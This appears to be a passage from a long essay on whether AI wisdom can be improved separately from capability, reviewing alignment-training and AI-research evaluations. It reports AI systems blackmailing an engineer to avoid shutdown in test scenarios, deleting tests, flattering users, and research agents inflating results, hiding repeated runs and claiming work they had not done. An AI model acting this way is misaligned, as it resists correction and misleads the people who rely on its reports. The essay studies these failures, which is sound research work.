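None of the benchmarks tests strategic competence. ETHICS comes nearest to testing philosophical competence, but a model can identify breaking a promise as usually wrong and still be unable to give a useful analysis of whether a government may exterminate a species. The study found that several traits peripheral to wisdom vary independently of capability and several others don't, but it didn't measure the traits central to wisdom.

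### Training recipes as a confounder

A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that presented the study's results, raised an objection that matters a great deal for the wisdom strategy. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply to them. A safety benchmark could therefore correlate with capability because of those techniques, even if capability itself contributed nothing. The three developers who bought different amounts of training in judgment were an example of this.

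The commenter added that the confounding could also work in reverse. More capable models know more about making weapons, which gives the weapons benchmarks in the study a strong negative correlation with capability. If developers removed that knowledge from their newest models, the correlation would turn positive. Someone could even deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

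One of the authors largely agreed, replying that the correlations aren't evidence of an intrinsic or causal connection, since they depend on which models and capability benchmarks one chooses. The author defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow. The author also thought the method made most sense within a class of models that share a training recipe, or even within one developer's family of models, an idea that an earlier draft of the paper emphasized more. Chat training, for instance, might tie truthfulness to capability in a way that nothing in base models does.

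Base models have not had the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, so differences in that training cannot explain a correlation among them. In the study, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 69.7% in base models and 81.2% in chat models. For sycophancy, the figures were −65.6% and −66.8%. Differences in chat training are therefore unlikely to fully explain either result, although differences in what text developers chose for the base models and how they filtered it could also contribute.

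The correlations also change over time. According to the post, TruthfulQA had seemed less correlated with scale in weaker models than it was by 2024, and it was reasonable to expect the same of sycophancy. If so, the −66.8% correlation would move toward zero and might eventually become positive. That could happen because more capable models understand better what users really need, or because developers became embarrassed by flattering models and trained the flattery out. These explanations have opposite implications for a funder, but the new correlation would be the same under either one.

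Another commenter pointed out that correlations leave out the slope, meaning how much a benchmark score rises for a given rise in capability. Two measures can rank models in the same order even if the best model is only slightly better than the worst on one of them. Differential acceleration depends on the slope because it determines how much judgment a project's capability spillover would have produced anyway. If a project adds 8 to wisdom (W) and 2 to capability (C), and each point of C normally brings one point of W, its differential effect is 6. If each point of C normally brings four points of W, the differential effect is zero. Correlations across models can't distinguish these cases, though a slope from one family of models with a shared recipe would be a reasonable first estimate.

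### Changing a model and measuring what moves

Researchers can test causal separability directly by giving one copy of a model training meant to improve its judgment and another copy a similar amount of ordinary training. They then measure judgment and general capability in both. If the copies differ in capability, researchers subtract the part of the judgment gap that this difference would normally produce. The judgment tests must use situations unlike those in the training, since otherwise the model may only have learned to do well on the test.

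Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did much of this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and described it in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to fix a serious failure. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A shorter Anthropic account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

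Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Training it on about ten thousand examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its reasons by discussing the values and ethics involved, the rate after training fell to about 3%, although the AI's choices were equally good in both sets of examples.

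In their most interesting dataset, which contained no such scenarios, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid wants to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without waiting for human approval. The AI declines to name a percentage. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing immediate automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. Training on this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as training on the best scenario dataset, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour.

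The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, an AI reviewed each answer and rewrote it to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, compared with about 1% with it.

In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material was not about blackmail. The team also tested whether such gains would survive reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good responses. In a smaller model they did, at least when the reinforcement learning was also aimed at making the model harmless.

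Some training carried over from giving advice to taking action, and from reading about good conduct to practising it, but other training carried over badly. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. The blackmail test alone would have made the problem look solved.

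This second pattern may be more common. In December, seven months after the results on ethical advice, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic, studying what happens inside models, and has no obvious reason to undersell the company's methods. A funder of wisdom research therefore needs tests in unfamiliar situations, because the decisions that matter most will be unlike anything in the training data.

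Kutasov and colleagues discuss results on misbehaviour, alignment audits and how well the models learned the constitution, but not general capability scores, so the experiments cannot give an exact differential effect. A gain in capability is still unlikely to explain the improvement. The advice dataset was tiny by the standards of AI training, so any accidental gain in capability was probably small. Greater capability had not reduced blackmail within the Claude 4 family either, since the researchers mention that Claude Opus 4, the larger model, was more prone to it than Claude Sonnet 4.

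A bigger problem is that refusing to blackmail is mostly a matter of disposition. Claude Sonnet 4 could presumably already identify blackmail as wrong, and the training made it act accordingly. The power-grid answer does look like good judgment in the fuller sense, but the researchers used such answers to train the model. They then scored how often it misbehaved, which doesn't show whether it had become a better adviser to power companies.

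### Experiments that also checked capability

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) checked capability in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 work as an automated researcher on mitigating ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the benchmark scores and tried again. One run on deception included more than 150 attempts.

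According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the researchers excluded any method that hurt the small model's general capabilities. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the behaviour. After so many attempts, some of this could have been luck or overfitting to the benchmarks, but the best methods also worked on benchmarks the AI had not seen during its search, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

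In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap with just over two thousand training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

Of all the available evidence, the sycophancy result comes closest to establishing premise 4 for one component of wisdom. In the 2024 correlations, more capable models were more sycophantic, so waiting for better models would not have looked like a promising cure. Two years later, an automated researcher could reduce sycophancy with a short course of training, nearly always by a published technique in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. This bears on wisdom because an adviser that tells a minister the truth is wiser than an equally capable one that doesn't.

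The researchers checked a limited set of capabilities chosen in advance, and Anthropic acknowledges that the methods may have damaged others. The check was also designed to catch losses of capability, but separability is in doubt when capability rises. Half an hour of training on one chip probably didn't raise it much, but a study of differential effects should report changes in both directions. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains from this training would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would go through next.

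A different design holds most of the training constant. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec (a description of how a model should behave) before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the earlier documents discussed. This difference comes from s, since nobody expects a model to become more capable by reading about one set of values instead of another.

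These experiments are fairly strong evidence that developers can change a model's dispositions separately from its general capability. They are much weaker evidence that developers can do the same for skill at philosophy or strategy, where no benchmark measures a bad behaviour to reduce and people often disagree about which answer is better.

### Capability without wisdom, and wisdom without much capability

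Differentially accelerating wisdom requires improving wisdom without equally improving capability, but people sometimes offer evidence of the reverse, that capability can exist without wisdom. Examples of the reverse are easy to find, such as the coding agent that deleted the tests and the capable chat models that flattered their users. Developers can even cause it by accident. Ren and colleagues found that the calibration error of chat models was on average 11.5% greater than that of base models, so the training that made models pleasant to talk to seems to have made their confidence less accurate.

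Such cases are good evidence against the view that wisdom comes automatically with capability, but weak evidence that people can supply the missing wisdom. Similarly, an engineer may know how to make a car faster without improving its brakes, yet not know how to improve the brakes.

The opposite combination, wisdom without much capability, would be far more useful. Leong's essay for AI Impacts proposes aiming for a "wisdom explosion", in which wisdom would build on itself as intelligence would in an intelligence explosion. Greater wisdom makes it easier to tell good advice from bad and to notice which assumptions need questioning, and both help in becoming wiser still. Leong prefers a version in which people and AI systems work together across several cooperating organisations, rather than one confined to a single AI.

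Leong thinks relatively weak base models might be enough for a wisdom explosion, because the wisest people one knows aren't all exceptionally intelligent. A wisdom explosion could then begin at a lower level of capability than an intelligence explosion, and therefore sooner. In the worked example, W might reach 120 while C was still at 90. Smaller models might also be easier to control. Leong concedes that o1, the 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, makes the early start less likely, because it suggests that computation at the time of answering plays a larger role.

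This is a much stronger claim than the strategy needs, since premise 4 allows the adviser to be as capable as any other model on the market. Leong's version is also more plausible for some components of wisdom than for others. A weak model could learn to admit that it doesn't know whether the mosquitoes will cross the border, but it could not work out how the neighbouring government would respond, what that would do to the regional alliance, or which concession might prevent it. People could do that thinking in Leong's mixed system, but then they would supply much of the capability, and they might struggle to keep up once decisions had to be made at the speed of AI.

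Leong's appeal to wise people is an anecdote, but psychologists have given the same people tests of wisdom and of intelligence. They generally find a positive but modest correlation, and its size depends a good deal on how they measure wisdom. The correlation may be stronger among models. Adults differ much less in intelligence than a half-billion-parameter model differs from a frontier one, and correlations tend to be weaker in a group whose members are fairly similar. People also acquire their judgment through decades of different jobs, friendships and mistakes, whereas developers train many models on overlapping text with similar methods, so factors other than capability explain less of the difference in models' judgment. Even among people, a modest correlation does not show whether wisdom can be taught. To find out, psychologists have to teach some people and not others, then test both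 groups.

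## Whether wise judgment keeps pace with capability by default

The third premise of the argument for differential acceleration is that, without special effort, AI will become dangerous before its judgment is good enough. People who reject this usually think that judgment will improve along with AI's other abilities, either because it is useful or because it is part of being intelligent. But they need to show that judgment will be good enough by the time AI becomes dangerous, not just eventually. In the worked example, when W = C − 20, wisdom rose as fast as capability and still arrived a year late.

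### Weak and strong philosophical competence

Cotton-Barratt, who ran the essay contest on automating wisdom, expects part of philosophical competence to arrive by default. Weak philosophical competence is skill at complex questions whose empirical answers nobody can yet test, where a clear framework leads to better predictions. Strong philosophical competence covers all philosophical questions, including those of metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true), which don't seem to have empirical grounding.

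The health ministry considering the gene drive needs both weak and strong competence. If the gene drive wipes out one mosquito species, another that also carries malaria might take its place. Nobody can test this before the release, but people will eventually see whether it happens, and an adviser with weak competence could work out which past extinctions are good comparisons. The ministry needs strong competence to judge whether it may exterminate a species at all, because nothing anyone observes after the release will settle that question.

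Cotton-Barratt thinks AI systems will probably have some weak competence by the time they approach strong superintelligence. It would help with many tasks, and mildly superintelligent systems would probably realise this. Developers can also select for it. They could test AI systems on problems whose answers only the developers know, see which training methods produce the best reasoning, and keep those methods. For example, they could train a model on text that omits everything written about one island since 1950, ask it how the rats that arrived that year affected the island's birds, and compare its answer with the records.

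This would help with alignment too. Whether a new AI system would do something that people would regard as terrible if they were better informed is ultimately an empirical question, so Cotton-Barratt argues that if people can keep AI systems roughly aligned until they have weak competence, a later failure of alignment becomes much less likely. But Cotton-Barratt makes no such prediction about strong competence, and is "still pretty worried" that it won't come by default.

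A commenter objected that high-energy physics also fits the definition of weak competence, and that a system could be superhuman at physics and still misjudge what people would regard as terrible. Cotton-Barratt agreed that developers could train a system to be good at one such field without making it good at the rest. A system that was good at several such fields without training on any of them would be better evidence of a general skill. This is a reasonable test that researchers could run.

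The prediction's timing is a bigger problem. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when capability reaches 130, and strong superintelligence begins at 200. If weak competence arrived at 190, Cotton-Barratt's prediction would be right, but the competence would have come well after AI became dangerous.

In late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was the leading model, the same commenter put the probability that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at 30% or 40%. The commenter assumed that developers would get the AI to try to do what they want but make no great effort to make it good at philosophy. "Philosophically competent" here means that the AI wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, through philosophical incompetence. Read literally, the estimate implies a 60–70% chance that a well-intentioned superintelligence would cause such a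 catastrophe unless somebody prevented it.

The commenter relied mostly on Dai's writings, but also on o1's results, which had improved far more in subjects with clear right answers than in subjects such as writing. At about the same time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 27% chance that AI philosophical competence would be "solved" five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Both figures are rough guesses about a vaguely defined event, and models have improved enormously since. They mainly show that some people who had thought about the question did not expect competence by default.

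### Philosophy as a by-product of intelligence

Another argument for competence by default is that general intelligence requires the ability to do philosophy. Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, defends this by identifying philosophical reasoning with the search for new ontologies. An ontology, in this sense, is a set of concepts that divides a subject into parts people can study separately. For example, chemists' ontology of atoms, molecules and reactions lets them ignore psychology.

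Ruthenis expresses this mathematically. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about some collection of things, and let H be a much shorter description of what they have in common. H is a good ontology if, for every fact Lᵢ,

P(Lᵢ | H, all the other L's) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

Once someone knows H, the rest of the collection barely helps them predict any one member. For example, someone who has never seen a tree can learn a lot about the next tree by looking at a hundred others, but someone who already has the concept of a tree learns very little from those hundred about how many leaves the next one has.

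A lot of difficult thinking uses an existing ontology. An engineer who turns the specification for a nuclear reactor into instructions for manufacturers reasons from a known ontology down to the details. Philosophical reasoning is the search for the ontology itself, and Ruthenis sees it outside philosophy too. Physicists do it when they look for a theory of everything, AI researchers when they try to find the basic units of a neural network, and entrepreneurs when they create a new kind of market. An AI that could do all of this work would have to reason philosophically.

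This argument gives good reason to doubt that an AI could make great scientific discoveries with no philosophical ability at all, but weaker reason to expect its philosophical ability to keep pace. Ruthenis suggests that finding an ontology takes more computation than applying one, so AI might become superb at applying existing concepts well before it is good at finding new ones. Ruthenis's examples also have a check that ethics lacks. Chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, partly because they weighed materials and found that it would need positive mass in some and negative mass in others. A bad moral concept might never fail so plainly, so the skill that Ruthenis describes is closer to weak competence than to strong competence.

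In *Can AI do philosophy?* (July 2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion from evolution. The blogger argues that solving puzzles in decision theory didn't help our ancestors have more children. Evolution selected for a broader ability to reason, which people then used to discover philosophical truths, such as that logical positivism (which dismissed unverifiable claims as meaningless) is false. Developers aim at clear thinking much more directly than evolution did, so their systems should eventually become better philosophers than people.

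The most important doubt about this argument, also raised in the essay, is that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent, so an AI that starts with the wrong assumptions would end up with a consistent set of mistakes. Suppose the ministry's adviser assumes that only the ministry's own citizens matter. More intelligence would help it find and remove any sympathy for the neighbouring country that contradicted this assumption. Bentham's Bulldog replies that whatever makes a system accurate about checkable matters may also give it good starting intuitions, but could see it "going either way". The essay gives a probability of only about 60%, with no date attached, that the world could even in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions.

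The analogy with evolution is also better evidence that AI will eventually become competent at wise judgment than that its judgment will keep pace with its capabilities. Human reason produced both philosophy and nuclear physics, but physicists built the atomic bomb about 35 years after discovering the nucleus, while philosophers have been arguing about ethics for more than two thousand years.

According to Bentham's Bulldog, the researcher Carl Shulman has proposed training several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, with one giving more weight to intuition, say, and another to simplicity. Developers would find out which does best at forecasting, mathematics and physical science, then ask that one the philosophical questions. This would take deliberate effort, so it isn't default progress, but like the default case it relies on skill at checkable questions carrying over to uncheckable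 ones. If success in ethics requires the right starting intuitions, a contest in forecasting may select the wrong AI.

### Being able to do philosophy and being disposed to do it

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), accepts much of the case for competence by default but is still worried. He is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, though the essay gives only his own views. It treats philosophy as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AI systems will have to do constantly. They need both the capability and the disposition to do this in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He thinks the capability will probably come eventually, since an AI that is better than people at everything is also better at this. He worries mainly about the disposition, because a superintelligence could know exactly how thoughtful people would extend the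 concept of honesty to a new situation and still act on some other concept.

His best example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but people have no settled view about emotional rhetoric, and a highly capable AI will face much stranger cases. Suppose the ministry's adviser can predict that the minister will approve the release if its report begins with the children who die of malaria, and refuse if it begins with the neighbour's objections. The report has to begin with something, and the adviser can't settle the matter by asking the minister which order would be fair, because it can also predict how each way of asking would affect the answer. It needs to understand manipulation well and care about acting on that understanding.

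Carlsmith suspects that philosophy is unusually hard to train for, even compared with other fields where feedback is poor. Researchers can't check a forecast about 2050 today, but they can find out which forecasting methods work by checking forecasts about next month or forecasts made years ago. In ethics they never get this kind of feedback. They can learn how moral opinion has changed and where people have come to agree, but this doesn't tell them whether the agreed opinion is right. For some questions, there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, only a way that people would recognise as theirs. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics.

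This fits Cotton-Barratt's distinction. Developers can train weak competence on easier, checkable questions, but such questions may not exist for much of strong competence.

Carlsmith also points out that "eventually" may not be soon enough. People will use AI systems for safety research long before those systems are superintelligent, so how much effort goes into teaching them philosophy could matter a great deal. But he thinks that many philosophical mistakes do little harm and that many big questions can wait. For example, people could leave decisions about settling space until they have better AI to help them. Manipulation is more urgent because the AIs that help with all the later work will be able to manipulate people throughout. If he is right, fairly few things must arrive on time, and a defender of premise 3 should be able to name them.

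His emphasis on disposition is mildly good news for the strategy, because the strongest evidence for separability comes from experiments in which developers changed a model's dispositions. But those experiments mostly involved behaviour such as blackmail, which hardly anyone finds philosophically difficult to classify. Training a model to avoid manipulation would be much harder in a case where philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

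### Scarce feedback and weaker incentives

Dai has warned for several years that AI could be especially bad at philosophy and long-range strategy. He argues, as he did to Goldhaber, that these fields lack the plentiful data and fast, easily obtained feedback that AI training depends on. He also blames people's poor understanding of metaphilosophy, since developers can't easily train a system to follow a method that nobody can describe.

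Finnveden's four differences between understanding the world and building things are similar reasons to expect a lag. In the same Forethought essay, he adds that it's easier to measure whether somebody has developed a powerful technology than whether they have correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. If people believe the forecast and don't release the technology, they never find out whether the forecast was right, and if they ignore it and it was right, they may not survive to use the result for training.

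One reply to Dai is that AI may become better at learning from small amounts of data, and there is recent evidence that it has. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, had models play a complex board game repeatedly and keep notes on what they learned. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to improve even after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten games.

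Ten games is very little experience by the standards of AI training, so the result is evidence against treating inefficient learning as a fixed feature of AI. But a player learns how each game ended and can start again with the same rules, which a government with a thirty-year policy cannot do. Dai found the ability to learn from little data frightening because it would also raise general capability. Better learning could therefore help judgment catch up or bring a dangerous level of capability closer, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

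A shortage of data may not hold back general capability for long either. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers several objections, including that AI might need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. That is compatible with Dai's fear, because an explosion in AI research doesn't require good data about grand strategy.

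Another reply to Dai is that models have already been trained on the philosophical literature, and human philosophers can grade their answers. If the models remained bad at philosophy, people would notice and wouldn't trust them with important decisions, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answers that people may be unable to defend themselves against bad arguments from AIs trained to be persuasive, and that people may also use powerful technology unwisely, for example by locking in their present values to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. He adds that a country can usually recover from a bad economic policy, but not from mistakes like these.

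Dai has the better argument about strong competence. People catch a bad mathematician because they can check the proofs. They will also catch an AI that contradicts itself about ethics or overlooks a well-known objection. But an AI that makes a subtle mistake in a fluent, consistent argument is much harder to catch, particularly if readers already like the conclusion.

Commercial incentives probably favour capability too. A company that automates drug discovery can sell the drugs, but automated metaethics has no obvious customer. This bias would be weaker if philosophical confusion started to hold up science or engineering, because companies would then pay to resolve it. Finnveden can imagine leading AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results with other institutions, but he can just as easily imagine them using their systems almost entirely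 for technical research.

More people pay for advice on strategy than on metaethics, which is one reason some people expect strategic competence to keep up with general capability. However, a chief executive who buys advice about a merger will rarely learn what would have happened without it. Clients know whether advice convinced them long before they can tell whether it was good, so the market may reward persuasiveness more than quality.

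### Is philosophy different from science?

If philosophers use roughly the same methods as scientists, then whatever automates science should also automate much of philosophy. In an online debate about this, one writer contrasted Dai's view with that of the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural science. On Williamson's view, philosophy pursues knowledge as other sciences do, progresses through small contributions from thousands of researchers, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics might even be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. Williamson argues for this mostly by trying to show that each proposed difference is either trivial or based on a false picture of philosophy or science.

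One critic replied that most of the claims would sound about as plausible with "religion" in place of "philosophy". This is a little unfair, since it leaves out Williamson's supporting arguments, but it identifies the right problem, which is that calling philosophy a science doesn't show that training methods that work for mathematics will also work for ethics.

Dai answered that people have fairly good explicit accounts of how mathematics and natural science work, including formal ones. Mathematics has axiomatic set theory, a short list of basic assumptions from which mathematicians can derive nearly everything else. Natural science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from observations. He challenged anyone who thinks philosophy is a science to produce something similar for philosophy.

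Solomonoff induction treats every hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of observations, written as 0s and 1s. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves its weight and simple hypotheses count for more. The method discards every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far. Then

probability that the next observation is 1 = (weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next) ÷ (weight of all the remaining programs that print something next)

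Suppose the observations so far are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and only two programs fit them. One is 20 bits long and keeps alternating, so it prints 1 next. The other is 25 bits long and alternates for five steps before printing only 0s. The shorter program has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next observation is 1 is 32/33, or about 97%.

No computer can carry out the full method, because it involves infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything more. It still defines ideal prediction precisely, but nobody can give a comparable definition of ideal philosophical thinking.

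Dai's challenge matters in practice, though Solomonoff induction is not the best illustration of it. Developers didn't make AI good at science by programming it with Solomonoff induction, and they may not need a theory of philosophy to make it good at philosophy. But formal foundations have turned out to be very useful in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof only because mathematicians have agreed on exact rules for what counts as one. Nobody knows how to write a proof checker for ethics.

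Other participants attributed the difference to feedback. An AI that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would keep failing at practical tasks until somebody corrected it, but an AI with a terrible moral view could succeed at everything it tried to do. Another participant proposed that philosophy is whatever remains once people have turned the questions they know how to study into separate fields, as they did with physics and logic. Philosophy would then be hard by definition, and whenever AI found a good method for answering a philosophical question, people would stop calling that question philosophy.

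One participant was more hopeful because of a different idea of philosophy, from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If philosophers' job is to clear up confusions in language rather than build theories, language models may already be approaching the best human philosophers. Companies also want models that clarify and criticise writing, so this skill would keep improving by default. An adviser with this skill could show the ministry that it had confused a question about extinction with a question about consent, but the ministry would still have to answer both questions.

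The participants also disagreed about whether people could check an AI philosopher's work. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a crossword. But checking that a chess move is the best one is about as hard as finding it, because it means considering every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on. Philosophical arguments may be similar if a good one must survive every possible objection. But people can recognise a decisive counterexample they wouldn't have thought of, so checking probably works better for rejecting bad philosophy than for confirming good philosophy. People could then train out many errors but wouldn't know when to stop.

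The writer who started the debate leaned towards Williamson but still thought that automating philosophy was an important problem. If AI progress became very rapid, even a small difference in pace could open a wide gap between capability and wisdom. Suppose wisdom rises by 9 points for every 10 points of capability. The gap grows by only 3 points when capability rises by 30, but by 50 points when capability rises by 500.

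### What AI could and could not do in 2026

AI systems did very well in 2026 on problems where a computer could check their work. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

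If Dai is right, we should expect this kind of success, because a proof checker gives fast and perfectly reliable feedback and takes few resources to run. The proofs are also some evidence against a wide gap between capability and wise judgment, since settling the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, required good decisions about which approaches to pursue. But Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, so some of those decisions were his.

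Tests of how well AIs do research give a better view of judgment, because a researcher has to decide what to try, how much an experiment proves and when to give up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with those of a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither AI had seen the researchers' paper or could search the internet.

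GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models then made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score. Their own records show that they knew this would be misleading. Sol left the repetitions out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

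A lack of original ideas can't fully explain the shortfall, because newer models that already knew the human technique also fell short of it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Abandoning the right answer on weak evidence looks like poor research judgment, although a fault in the implementation could have produced misleading results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this sort of decision more closely. They took research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble the data it was designed for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days,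 $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for computing. The human researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and needed human help with only one technical fault. Their first ideas were also good and resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents gave up on them after small tests, often with artificial data or examples they had picked by hand. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no method of the kind it was looking for could work, which one of the human researchers called "a huge leap".

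The agents also made poor use of good criticism. A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft, found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims rather than starting again, although both finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent.

This pattern is hard to classify as either a lack of ability or a lack of disposition. The model could identify the faults when reviewing the paper but didn't act on them when writing one. That would suggest a problem of disposition, which developers might be able to fix through training. But the reviewer may have rejected everything, and Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether it did because both papers deserved rejection. They also disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged poorly or had become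 stuck in their early beliefs.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. The new agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to test its best idea properly.

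A larger study found similar weaknesses. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for follow-ups to their own papers, and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 of the resulting projects. They could see the conditions and had no time limit. None of the 135 papers they produced met every condition. In 114 of them, an automated judge found a failure of integrity, most often a claim to have done work that the agent hadn't done, or numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The agents also tended to check their work too leniently, stick with failing approaches and shrink the task without permission.

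Success required meeting every condition, so the zero is less damning than it sounds. The differences between models may be more informative. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, the older GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. If the newest models are becoming more honest about their research without any special effort, that would be some evidence that wisdom keeps pace with capability by default. But the judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which may have graded its own papers more leniently, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much effort went into making the model honest.

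Together, these studies are fairly strong evidence that AI agents' research judgment lagged behind their engineering in 2026, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap in future. None of them measured judgment and general capability across several generations of models, which would be necessary to tell whether W = C, W = C − 20, or the gap keeps growing. Kirgis and colleagues found that more reasoning produced better literature reviews and clearer writing, but the same basic failures remained. Other work suggests rapid improvement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI on tasks that Epoch's staff do, including planning research projects, and the best models averaged 65%. In an earlier and smaller attempt, AI had failed every task.

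Research judgment is also only one kind of judgment, and it is unusually easy to train because a poor choice of experiment often produces a disappointing result within days. If agents still struggle with research, they are unlikely to be excellent at long-range strategy already. But none of the studies tested strategy or ethics, and a model could be better at advising a minister than at running a laboratory, since it has read much more about the former.

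The same results may offer only limited reassurance about timing. If AI cannot take over AI research without good research judgment, an intelligence explosion cannot start before AI has this part of wisdom. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that AI progress may not depend on open-ended research of the kind they tested. Companies might get a long way by having agents improve one measurable score after another, which agents already do well. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even full automation of AI research would not be enough for superintelligence in every field, so AI could become far better at building AI than at everything else. Even excellent research judgment would also be only part of what people need from a wise adviser. For example, an AI could be very good at choosing the experiment that shows how to train a more capable successor but have no useful advice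 on whether to train it.

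## Calibration and strategic insight as partly separable components

The weak research judgment of AI agents in 2026 is evidence about one component of wisdom, and other components may depend more or less on general capability. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is probably the easiest to improve separately from general capability. Strategic competence is probably among the hardest, and it is more dangerous if misused.

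### What a forecasting score measures

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. They count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

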